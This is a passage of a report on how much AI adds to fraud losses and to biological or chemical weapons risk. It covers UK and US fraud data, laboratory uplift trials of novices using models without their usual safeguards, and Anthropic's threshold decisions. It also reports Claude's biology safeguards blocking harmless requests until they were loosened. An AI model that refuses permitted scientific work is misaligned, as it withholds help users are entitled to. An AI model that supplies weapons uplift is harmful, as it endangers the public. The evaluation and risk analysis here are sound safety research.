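| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% | £460 million | −5% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% | £484 million | +5% |
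| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% | £576 million | +19% |

American losses grew by about 40% a year from 2018 to 2022 and, after ChatGPT arrived, by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. The average annual increase in dollars still rose, from $1.9 billion to $3.5 billion. In Britain, losses fell in 2023, the first full year in which criminals could use ChatGPT, and in 2025 they were still below their 2021 level, even before adjusting for inflation.

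These figures don't rule out a large effect from AI. The pandemic pushed people online and may have caused much of the rise in 2020 and 2021, so without AI, growth might then have fallen to 10% a year instead of 27%. But the totals provide no evidence that anything changed in 2022. Criminals could use the same chatbots against both countries, so the difference between the two suggests that banks, laws and payment habits matter a great deal.

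In the United States, the number of complaints rose by only 27% from 2020 to 2025, while losses rose fivefold, so the average loss went from about $5,300 to $20,700. If AI mainly let scammers talk to more people, the number of victims should have risen much more. Cryptocurrency is one likely reason for the bigger losses, since complaints that mentioned it accounted for $11.4 billion in 2025.

People aged 60 and over account for roughly two-thirds of the rise in American losses in 2025. According to AARP, an organisation for older Americans, they reported losing $7.7 billion that year, about 60% more than in 2024. Scammers may have become better at deceiving older people, with or without AI, or may have targeted them because they have the most savings.

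Strozniak (2026), in *New FBI report shows internet crimes continued to soar in 2025*, reports that phishing complaints fell from nearly 300,000 in 2023 to 193,000 in 2024 and 191,561 in 2025. Over the same period, phishing losses rose from $19 million to $216 million. This might mean that better messages now fool people who would once have recognised and reported a clumsy one, but people may also have stopped reporting emails that cost them nothing.

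Phishing probably contributes to more than the 1% of losses attributed to it. The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, so it may count losses from a phishing email that leads to a fake invoice as business email fraud.

### Scams that grew in Britain and scams that shrank

British banks divide authorised payment fraud into eight types. If AI were driving the increase, the types it helps with most should have grown fastest. The table shows UK Finance's figures for six of the eight types.

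| Scam | Cases in 2022 | Cases in 2025 | Change in cases | Change in losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods or services that never arrive | 117,170 | 175,809 | +50% | +76% |
| Fake investments | 10,085 | 14,893 | +48% | +94% |
| Romance | 3,649 | 6,335 | +74% | +25% |
| Advance fees | 27,329 | 24,080 | −12% | +81% |
| Redirected invoices | 3,340 | 2,305 | −31% | −17% |
| Impersonating a chief executive | 432 | 197 | −54% | −58% |

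Romance scams look like the best evidence for an AI effect, but whatever was driving their increase predates ChatGPT. Cases grew by about 25% a year between 2020 and 2022, and by about 20% a year afterwards. The later growth amounted to a 74% rise, while the average loss fell from about £8,600 to £6,200. Herley's model would predict something like this, because when conversations take less work, scammers can profit from pursuing people with less money. Scams that begin with romance and end in a fake investment may also be counted in the investment row, where losses nearly doubled.

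British losses to callers posing as police or bank staff fell by 18% in 2025, which UK Finance attributes to investment in prevention and customer education. Banks recorded only 197 cases of criminals posing as chief executives that year, with an average loss of just over £28,000, even though cloned voices and faked video should make this kind of fraud easier. Banks can check whether the name on an account matches the person the customer means to pay, which works even if the voice on the phone is perfect. AI may therefore have made impersonation more convincing without making it more profitable. The name check is little use in romance and investment scams, where the customer intends to pay the scammer.

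The figures also lag behind advances in AI. A victim may take years to realise that an investment or a relationship was fake, and UK Finance records the loss only once the bank has confirmed the fraud. Many of the cases in the 2025 column therefore began earlier, and in some of them the fraudsters used much weaker AI models or none.

The newest British figures are somewhat more consistent with an AI effect. *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, losses from authorised payment fraud rose 22% year on year to £316 million, and cases rose 25% to 138,345. Advance-fee cases more than doubled, and their losses rose 73%. If the second half is similar, 2026 will pass the 2021 peak.

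Fake sales made up 69% of all cases, with an average loss of roughly £700. They often need only a short chat between buyer and seller. Squire's furniture experiment showed that a model can handle such a chat for about a cent. Unauthorised fraud, such as the use of stolen card details, fell slightly over the same period.

But there are other explanations. UK Finance traces 58% of the cases to online platforms, where fake sellers can easily advertise, and wants the platforms to verify sellers. Since October 2024, Britain has also required banks to refund most victims of these scams, which gives people with small losses more reason to report them.

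Losses are rising elsewhere too. The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026) reports that fraudulent payments in Ireland rose by more than a quarter in 2025, much like the American increase. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports over 220,000 filings to Britain's National Fraud Database from January to June 2026, the most for any first half of a year. Simultaneous increases in several countries suggest a shared cause. Candidates include AI, cryptocurrency, social media advertising and the growth of the scam compounds.

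### Attempts, losses and claims about AI

A bank's loss figures leave out attempts that fail. If AI doubled the number of scam attempts and banks stopped all the extra ones, recorded cases wouldn't change. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection and helped sponsor UK Finance's annual report, claims in the report's foreword that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62% in 2025. Confirmed cases of authorised fraud rose by only 7% across the industry. The two figures cover different banks and may define a scam differently, but if both are roughly right, the share of attempts that succeeded fell sharply.

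This would be consistent with AI producing many low-effort attempts that banks mostly stop. But BioCatch doesn't say how many of the attempts used AI, and it benefits commercially if the threat looks serious. The same foreword claims, again without a count, that criminals use AI to "scale and refine attacks". Its estimate that consumers worldwide lost £430 billion to fraud in 2025 comes from the other sponsor, Nasdaq Verafin, which also sells anti-fraud software. That estimate is many times larger than the official totals in this section combined, and it doesn't isolate AI's contribution either.

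News reports can make claims about AI's role in fraud sound like findings. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* attributes to UK Finance the view that AI created a "lower barrier for entry" for criminals, and gives the amount they stole, half a billion pounds, in the same sentence. That figure comes from bank records, which classify scams by type, payment method and where the contact began, but not by whether a criminal used AI.

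Investigators are increasingly unable to tell where a scam began. In 2022, they couldn't identify the origin of 1% of the cases UK Finance analysed, which accounted for 4% of the losses. By 2025, this had risen to 11% of cases and 24% of losses. If neither the victim nor the bank can say whether a scam began with a phone call or an advert, they are unlikely to know whether a chatbot wrote the messages.

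### What criminals and AI companies reveal

Criminals know which tools they use, and some discuss them online. Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, which contains more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. The posts go back over 15 years, so the researchers could compare AI with earlier waves of criminal automation.

Researchers have considered two ways AI might change cybercrime. In the "Stand-Alone Complex" scenario, criminals sell AI tools that do the work of a whole gang, so one person can run an operation that used to need many. In the "Vibercrime" scenario, chatbots that write code make it easier for beginners to get started, but the business stays much the same.

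The researchers found little sign of major disruption so far. Skilled people use chatbots to check for errors and to write routine code they used to copy from websites. Beginners get little from them, because they can already buy or download working scripts and use them without understanding the code. Beginners also join these communities for company and status, which a chatbot can't offer, so the researchers think people have overstated the danger of unrestricted models as hacking tutors. The largest changes were in bulk work, including writing the first messages of a scam.

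This conflicts with the claim that AI lowered the barrier to entry, at least for the technical side of crime. It fits better with the economics of fraud. Hughes and colleagues describe the "boring" work of administration, handling customers and getting the money out as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses, and AI can help with some of that work. They also describe new technology as spreading slowly, with many failed experiments before somebody finds a use that others copy, so a small effect in the records up to 2025 is weak evidence about the next few years.

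Forum posts have their own bias, because scammers with a profitable new method have good reason to keep quiet about it and people selling AI tools have good reason to exaggerate. The study also leaves out the romance-baiting compounds, which may be one reason it found so little disruption.

AI companies can see the work criminals do with their models, which doesn't appear in forum posts or police reports. For example, OpenAI caught a Cambodian network using ChatGPT. This is direct evidence of use that doesn't rely on a victim's guess or a criminal's boast.

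But the company usually can't see whether anyone paid, because the money moves through a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange. It also can't see work done on open-weight models. A rise in closed accounts could mean more fraud, or the same amount of fraud and better detection.

### How to isolate AI's share

Even a perfect count of scams that involved AI wouldn't measure the harm that AI added, because many of those scams would have happened anyway. If r is the ratio of what the scammers stole with AI to what they would have stolen without it, then:

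added loss = losses in scams that used AI × (1 − 1/r)

Even if every cryptocurrency investment scam reported to the FBI in 2025 used AI, the FBI's tables would not show how much of the $7.2 billion stolen was due to AI. If AI increased the thieves' takings by 10%, it added about $650 million. If it doubled the takings, it added $3.6 billion. If it only replaced translators, it added nothing to victims' losses, although the gangs kept more of the money.

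To estimate the share of scams that use AI, investigators could draw 1,000 fraud cases at random, collect the messages with the victims' permission, and ask AI companies whether their systems had produced the text. The estimate would no longer depend on what victims noticed. It would be a minimum, because this method would miss text from open-weight models and text a person had rewritten.

Estimating r requires a comparison. Records seized from a scam compound might show that some teams got access to a chatbot months before others. If monthly takings per worker rose from $1,500 to $2,100 in the teams with early access, and from $1,500 to $1,700 in the teams still waiting, then takings in the early teams would probably have risen by about $200 without the chatbot. The chatbot therefore added about $400 of the $600 increase per worker a month. This estimate holds only if the managers didn't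 give the chatbot to their best teams first.

Another test is to compare fraud losses across countries with different languages, using figures that banks already collect. If fluent translation has opened new markets to gangs, losses since 2022 should have risen faster in countries whose languages few scammers could write than in English-speaking ones. Researchers would have to allow for changes in refund rules and reporting, which could easily have a larger effect than translation.

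AI companies and banks could also work together when a company closes a gang's accounts. The bank would track payments to the gang for the next few weeks and compare them with payments to similar gangs that still had access. A lasting fall would suggest the model had been valuable and hard to replace. If payments didn't change, the gang probably switched to another model or went back to writing its own messages. Fake sales would be the best place to start, because victims often pay the same day, while a romance scam may take weeks to produce its first payment.

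## How much AI helps with biological and chemical weapons

Researchers who study fraud can look for AI's effects in millions of real crimes. Biological and chemical attacks are too rare for that, so researchers have to test how much AI would help. They ask models questions, get volunteers to write plans, or watch untrained people do harmless laboratory work. The more realistic tests cost more, and so far they have tended to show less help from AI.

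### Barriers beyond knowledge

Someone who had memorised every relevant textbook would still need a place to work, equipment, and materials that suppliers may refuse to sell to a stranger. He would also need practical skill and the judgement to notice when something had gone wrong, and he would have to avoid injuring himself or making a supplier, colleague or neighbour suspicious. Finally, he would have to want to kill people indiscriminately, and very few people with the right skills do.

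A chatbot can supply knowledge and perhaps some of the judgement, but not the materials or the intent. A state needs this help less than a lone attacker does, because it can hire its own experts. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis which concludes that limits on information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that other countries mostly have to rely on deterrence against a state programme.

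Most of the argument is about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up through practice and find hard to write down. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio think that people who find this barrier reassuring are confusing basic laboratory techniques with the ability to diagnose undocumented failures. The basic techniques take days to learn with a teacher and weeks without one, while diagnosing such failures takes years of experience. Jia and colleagues believe that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic techniques.

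American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students compete each year to engineer new biological systems. These figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. But nearly all of these students learned in proper laboratories with teachers, and an attacker may have to learn alone and in secret.

### Questions and written plans

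In the cheapest tests, researchers ask a model questions about biology and compare its answers with those of experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading models already outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting. But experts write these questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong.

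In 2024, RAND and OpenAI each ran a written exercise in which people planned or researched parts of a biological attack, some with a language model and some without. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from using the model, but the models they used are long out of date.

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a later exercise at Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial at six other developers, apparently not counting OpenAI's 2024 study.

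Groups this small can reliably detect only a very large benefit. With nine people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average person with AI outscores about 92% of the people without it. Vaccaro and colleagues criticize studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for having too few participants and, in some cases, no control group.

Amazon's trial had 527 people, which largely solved the problem of sample size, but it still assessed only written plans. A specialist can judge from a plan whether it makes sense, but not whether its author could carry it out.

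### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested that directly in an eight-week trial, which they call the largest and longest of its kind. It took place in the summer of 2025 at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 volunteers were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the relevant laboratory work. An industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

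Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI tools.

The volunteers worked without human guidance on five tasks. Three of them (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) formed a core series that stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told the volunteers what to achieve, but the volunteers had to find a method, choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and try again if they failed. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

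| Result | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Grew cells successfully | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 | |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | |
| Typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

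The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, completing all three core tasks, but the difference could easily be chance. The best evidence that AI helped comes from the cell-growing task, where the AI group succeeded more often and finished about six days sooner. Among everyone who started the trial, the difference in success on that task narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended regularly (p = 0.025), but this was one of several comparisons, and the test was one-sided, which makes it easier to find a benefit.

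The AI group also tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones, so an early lead is counted again at later steps. Still, someone who gets most of the way in eight weeks might finish with more time.

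Both groups of volunteers named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Those who used AI most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

### What the null result can rule out

The interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If about 6.6% of novices would succeed with the internet alone, the data are compatible with AI cutting that share to under 2% or raising it to about 17%. At the usual standard of confidence, the data rule out the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example threshold, but they don't rule out a doubling.

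The results also don't rule out the relative benefit that experts had expected. Before the trial, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, a ratio of 2.25. They clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but their ratio is inside the interval, so they could still have been right about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances.

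The trial was too small to reliably detect whether AI helped with such a difficult sequence of tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled a novice's odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Even if AI had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed it about a quarter of the time.

A statistical model that combined the results from all five tasks produced the 1.42 in the table. It gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all on a typical task. This analysis was chosen after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it probably gives the best available estimate of how much mid-2025 models helped a novice in the laboratory.

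A gain of 1.4 times is modest for a single task, but gains at successive stages multiply. If AI raised the chance of success at each of a plot's five stages from 30% to 42%, the whole plot would succeed more than five times as often. The trial can't show whether this would happen, because it left out several stages. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to hide their work.

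### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the volunteers' chat logs and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Many people read the result as proof that chatbots can't replace hands-on skill, but the wrong advice may also help explain it.

In the DNA task, volunteers had to choose the right pieces and the right method before doing any work by hand. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 finished the task, so hands-on work seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested several extra pieces, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method.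 That left 29 who could have succeeded. The 12 who did were 41% of that group, compared with 21% of the original 56.

If all 60 had made the right choices and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But it suggests that better advice alone could have roughly doubled the number who completed this task.

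The cell-growing task supports a similar conclusion. It depends heavily on hands-on skill, and the researchers had expected it to be hard, but more than half of the volunteers without AI managed it. This supports Jia and colleagues' view that novices can learn basic techniques. Far more people than expected failed at choosing DNA pieces, which a model could in principle have done for them.

Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and RAND, report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect a trial with newer models to find more uplift. Their analysis is a good reason to run that trial but can't replace it, because people can still misunderstand correct advice, or may choose the right materials and then fail at the next step.

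### Exercises with newer models

Much of the public evidence on newer models comes from smaller exercises that end with a written plan. In one exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five biologists with people skilled at using language models and gave each team 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease, and the other three had a general microbiologist.

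The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The model may have made up for most of the missing expertise, but no team worked without the model, so the task may not have needed a specialist.

Anthropic also had experts in biological and chemical defence develop attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. The typical biologist gave it a 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists gave it a 3, comparing it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. These three ratings differ too much for their average to mean much. No expert has yet given a model a 4, the score for insights that only a few people in the world could provide.

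Anthropic ran larger exercises for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI companies' safety documents, quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The exercises used two harmless scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. The teams had 16 hours, or about two working days, so Mythos 5.2 made them roughly seven times as fast and Opus 5.5 about four times.

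However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model seems to have helped people write much faster without making their plans likely to work. The graders also had to estimate the speed-up, because nobody timed a team working without the model. Of the 16 participants, 13 in one scenario and 14 in the other thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without it. They may be right, but the laboratory trial gives reason to doubt such opinions. Participants in that trial who had no AI grew more confident that it would have helped them, but the results showed no clear benefit.

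### How Anthropic has acted on the evidence

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards without waiting for proof that the model helps novices. The company explained in the model's *System card* (2025) that it couldn't rule out dangerous uplift. It has treated its most capable models with similar caution since then. It says it is hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 passes the lower threshold, which covers help with known weapons, but it treats the model as though it does. It considers the remaining risk low but not negligible.

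The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, treats the model the same way. Anthropic decided that Opus 5.5 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers help with new weapons, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced original ideas, judged strategy badly, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. In November, Anthropic made the same decision about Mythos 5.2.

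The higher threshold has been a closer call. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, Anthropic called its decision much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help a well-resourced group. The company then updated the threshold, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026), so decisions made before and after the update may not be exactly comparable.

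Safeguards based on uncertain evidence can block legitimate scientific work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because too many harmless requests were triggering them. It kept the restrictions on areas such as virology and toxicology, where the same work can serve medicine or weapons. Anthropic also releases its top model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

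### Would the tests catch a sudden change?

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below the higher threshold, but he isn't convinced that Anthropic's method would catch a sudden change before it happened. Each new model does a little better than the last, and the company then makes a judgement. He wants to know how high the numbers would have to be to change that judgement.

His doubt seems well founded. The decision depends on a handful of weaknesses, and a model might lose several of them at once, or somebody might find a way to work around them. The teams that used Mythos 5.2 also had significant trouble with the software around the model. If that trouble held them back, better software could make the same model more dangerous months after it passed its tests.

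Anthropic could partly answer the criticism by publishing its trigger in advance. For example, it could commit to treating a model as over the threshold if general biologists using it produced plans that scored 6 out of 10 for feasibility. This wouldn't help predict a sudden change, but it would make one harder for the company to explain away.

The public versions also have safeguards against biological misuse, which would limit the damage if a model turned out to have crossed the higher threshold unnoticed. The danger would be greater if thieves copied the model or if a comparable model came out with open weights.

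### Help for novices and help for experts

So far, people who already have some expertise seem to get more out of these models. Mythos 5.1 gave over-optimistic plans, guessed at figures and sometimes made errors of a factor of ten or more. Anthropic found that people who knew enough to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. When some of Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a dangerous agent, they needed their own training to ask useful questions, and their plans were only marginally feasible.

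There is also some evidence of worrying use by scientists. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026) reported in September that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases and points out that Anthropic acted voluntarily, with no law to protect the public if a company chose not to. The same research may have a peaceful purpose, and the cases don't show how much the model helped, as a scientist may have been able to do the work without it.

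A large relative gain for a novice can matter less than a small one for an expert. If AI made a novice ten times as likely to succeed, from 0.001% to 0.01%, and an expert only 10% more likely, from 1% to 1.1%, the expert's chance would rise by about 11 times as many percentage points as the novice's. Help for novices would add more successful attacks only if more than about 11 novices made an attempt for every expert who did. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but there are certainly far more novices than experts in the world.

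A laboratory trial for experts would need a different task, since experts could already do much of what the volunteers failed to do. The trial would have to measure whether AI let them finish work they couldn't otherwise finish, or only saved them some reading. Experts are also scarce and expensive, so the trial would usually have few participants.

### The trouble with harmless tasks

Researchers can't let volunteers make a weapon, so every trial uses a harmless task that may be much easier than the real one. Hong's volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory, a store of suitable materials and no reason to hide. They did each task separately, without having to combine the results, and the DNA task was simpler than real work of that kind. A model might help a great deal under these conditions and still be of little use to someone working secretly without a proper laboratory.

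The test can also make a model look safer than it is. The volunteers worked alone and weren't allowed to study at home, whereas a determined attacker could work for years with friends and learn to use the model much better than a student can in four hours of training. Some models also refuse parts of a test, even in versions Anthropic trained without the usual safeguards, and these refusals can be mistaken for a lack of ability.

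These errors don't necessarily cancel out, and nobody can check how much they do without running the dangerous experiment that the harmless one replaced. As a partial solution, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest measuring how similar tasks are, then testing whether performance on one predicts performance on others like it. As an example of a minimum standard, they propose that results on the harmless task should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks.

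That would be better than choosing a task because it seems realistic. But a task could meet the standard and still leave nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Researchers could also compare harmless tasks only with one another, so they would still have to use judgement to extrapolate from the most difficult harmless task to a real weapon.

Tests may reflect reality even less well for chemical weapons. Hong's trial involved no weapons chemistry, and the evidence from Amazon and Anthropic consists of written plans and experts' ratings. A chemist who finds a plan convincing can't tell how many people could follow it without poisoning themselves.

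## Comparing many small losses with a rare catastrophe

Fraud costs people billions of dollars every year, while no attacker has yet used AI to start an epidemic. One way to compare the two is to convert both to expected dollars a year, then work out how much AI would have to raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe for the losses to be equal:

break-even rise in yearly chance = fraud losses AI adds per year ÷ cost of one catastrophe

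Suppose, for illustration, that AI adds $5 billion a year to fraud losses and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The added expected losses are equal if AI raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000. If AI adds only $893 million, the amount Americans reported losing in 2025 in complaints that mentioned AI, the break-even increase is about 1 in 11,000. If it adds $20 billion, nearly as much as all the losses reported to the FBI that year, the break-even increase is 1 in 500.

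*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives some support to the upper part of this range. The median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to reach $31 billion in 2026 if AI advances rapidly and $25 billion if it advances slowly. For 2031, the forecasts were $70 billion and $46 billion. The gaps between the scenarios, $6 billion and $24 billion, leave out part of AI's contribution, because criminals use AI in both. They also include losses from hacking.

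Lloyd's, the London insurance market, modelled a pandemic at three levels of severity. It estimated that the world would lose $7.3 trillion of output over five years in the mildest case and $41.7 trillion in the worst, with a weighted average of $13.6 trillion. If AI adds $5 billion to fraud losses, the break-even probability is about 1 in 1,500 for the mildest case and 1 in 8,300 for the worst. This calculation applies mainly to biological weapons. A chemical attack would probably cost far less, because a chemical doesn't spread from person to person.

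### What forecasters expect

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported predictions from 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The increase of 1.2 percentage points is 24 times the break-even of 0.05 points.

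Most of the experts thought AI wouldn't pass this test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had passed it by April 2025. If the experts' conditional forecasts had been a good guide to later beliefs, later estimates should have been close to 1.5%. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median was still 0.3%. The two panels differed, but the later question was if anything broader, because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Perhaps the test seemed less alarming once a model had passed it and nothing terrible had followed.

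The forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the 77 forecasters put the chance at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is 200 times as high. If a catastrophe cost $10 trillion, those two probabilities would mean expected losses of $500 million and $100 billion a year. Both estimates cover every human-caused outbreak, including laboratory accidents, so AI accounts for only part of the risk.

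Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the forecasters again after they had learned the results of Hong's laboratory trial, in which AI gave novices no clear advantage. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also disagreed much less, but they had seen one another's answers as well as the trial results. When they imagined a new trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate was 0.7%.

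In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of GovAI, a research organisation, considers a future AI that greatly improves science graduates' laboratory skills and attack planning. He calculates the risk by multiplying the number of people able to make a virus by the chances that they would try, succeed and start an epidemic. By his estimate, without new safeguards, the AI would raise the yearly chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. He puts the added harm at 12,000 deaths a year, or about $100 billion if each life is valued at $8.75 million, a standard figure in American cost-benefit analysis.

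His ranges are very wide. The 1.0% could be anything from 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters reached a slightly lower result, a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, but they had seen his estimates first. The $100 billion also depends on AI reaching abilities that the laboratory trial didn't find. If there is only a 5% chance that current models have reached them, the figure falls to $5 billion, the same as the illustrative figure for fraud.

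Safeguards could change the comparison as much as new abilities do. In another scenario from the 2025 survey, AI lets half of non-experts make influenza, and the median expert's estimate rises from 0.3% to 1.25%. The estimate falls to 0.4% if AI companies make their safeguards harder to bypass and the law requires sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. AI then adds 0.1 percentage points, which is still twice the break-even.

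### The thin record of past attacks

Forecasters have little history to check these numbers against. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, or about one a year. The only deaths were the five caused by the 2001 anthrax letters. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* counts 123 events involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020, or about four a year. The rate depends heavily on what researchers count, since some lists include hoaxes and threats.

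The cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the largest known biological weapons programme outside a government. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and that the head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology. Its members tried repeatedly to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, apparently without harming anyone. The cult's 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, by contrast, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders (1999) in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

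Aum's failure is good evidence that money and a scientific education weren't enough in the 1990s, but weaker evidence about the future. Bleek attributes much of the failure to the cult's bungling, which another group might avoid, and warns against generalising from such a strange case.

The absence of a terrorist epidemic doesn't rule out the forecasts either. By the formula used earlier for rare attacks, 50 years without one rules out only rates above about 6% a year, which is 20 times the median forecast of 0.3%.

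### How a rare extreme can dominate an average

Most terrorist attacks kill few people or none, but a handful kill a great many. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use earlier research on chemical and biological terrorism, which found roughly this pattern:

chance that an attack kills at least x people = x^(−0.5)

An attack that kills at least ten times as many people is therefore still about a third as likely. One attack in 100 kills 10,000 people or more, and one in 10,000 kills 100 million or more. If no attack could kill more than 10,000 people, the average toll would be about 200. If the limit were 100 million, the average would be about 20,000. Ninety-nine attacks in 100 would be the same under either limit, so a century of ordinary attacks would hardly help anyone tell which average is right.

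Millett and Snyder-Beattie also use the pattern to estimate a yearly risk, but their estimate seems too high. They assume one attack a year, although the formula treats every attack as killing at least one person and nearly all the attacks on their list killed nobody. Their assumption gives about a 0.3% chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people. With one deadly attack in 43 years, as their list suggests, the chance is about 0.007%. These results happen to be close to the median and the lower quartile of the 77 forecasts, so reasonable people could read the same short record and disagree as much as the forecasters did.

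Righetti's estimate has a similar problem. His figures of 2,000 deaths a year without the new AI and 14,000 with it are the medians of his simulations. The averages must be higher, because the worst results are so much worse than the typical ones. If his results follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for skewed data, the averages are about four times the medians. The added harm is then about 50,000 deaths a year and more than $400 billion, instead of 12,000 deaths and $100 billion, with no change to his assumptions about attackers.

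Natural pandemics raise the same difficulty. The National Academies' *The Neglected Dimension of Global Security* (2016) estimated the expected cost of pandemics at more than $60 billion a year. This was twice the World Bank's estimate because the report's model allowed for rarer and more extreme outcomes.

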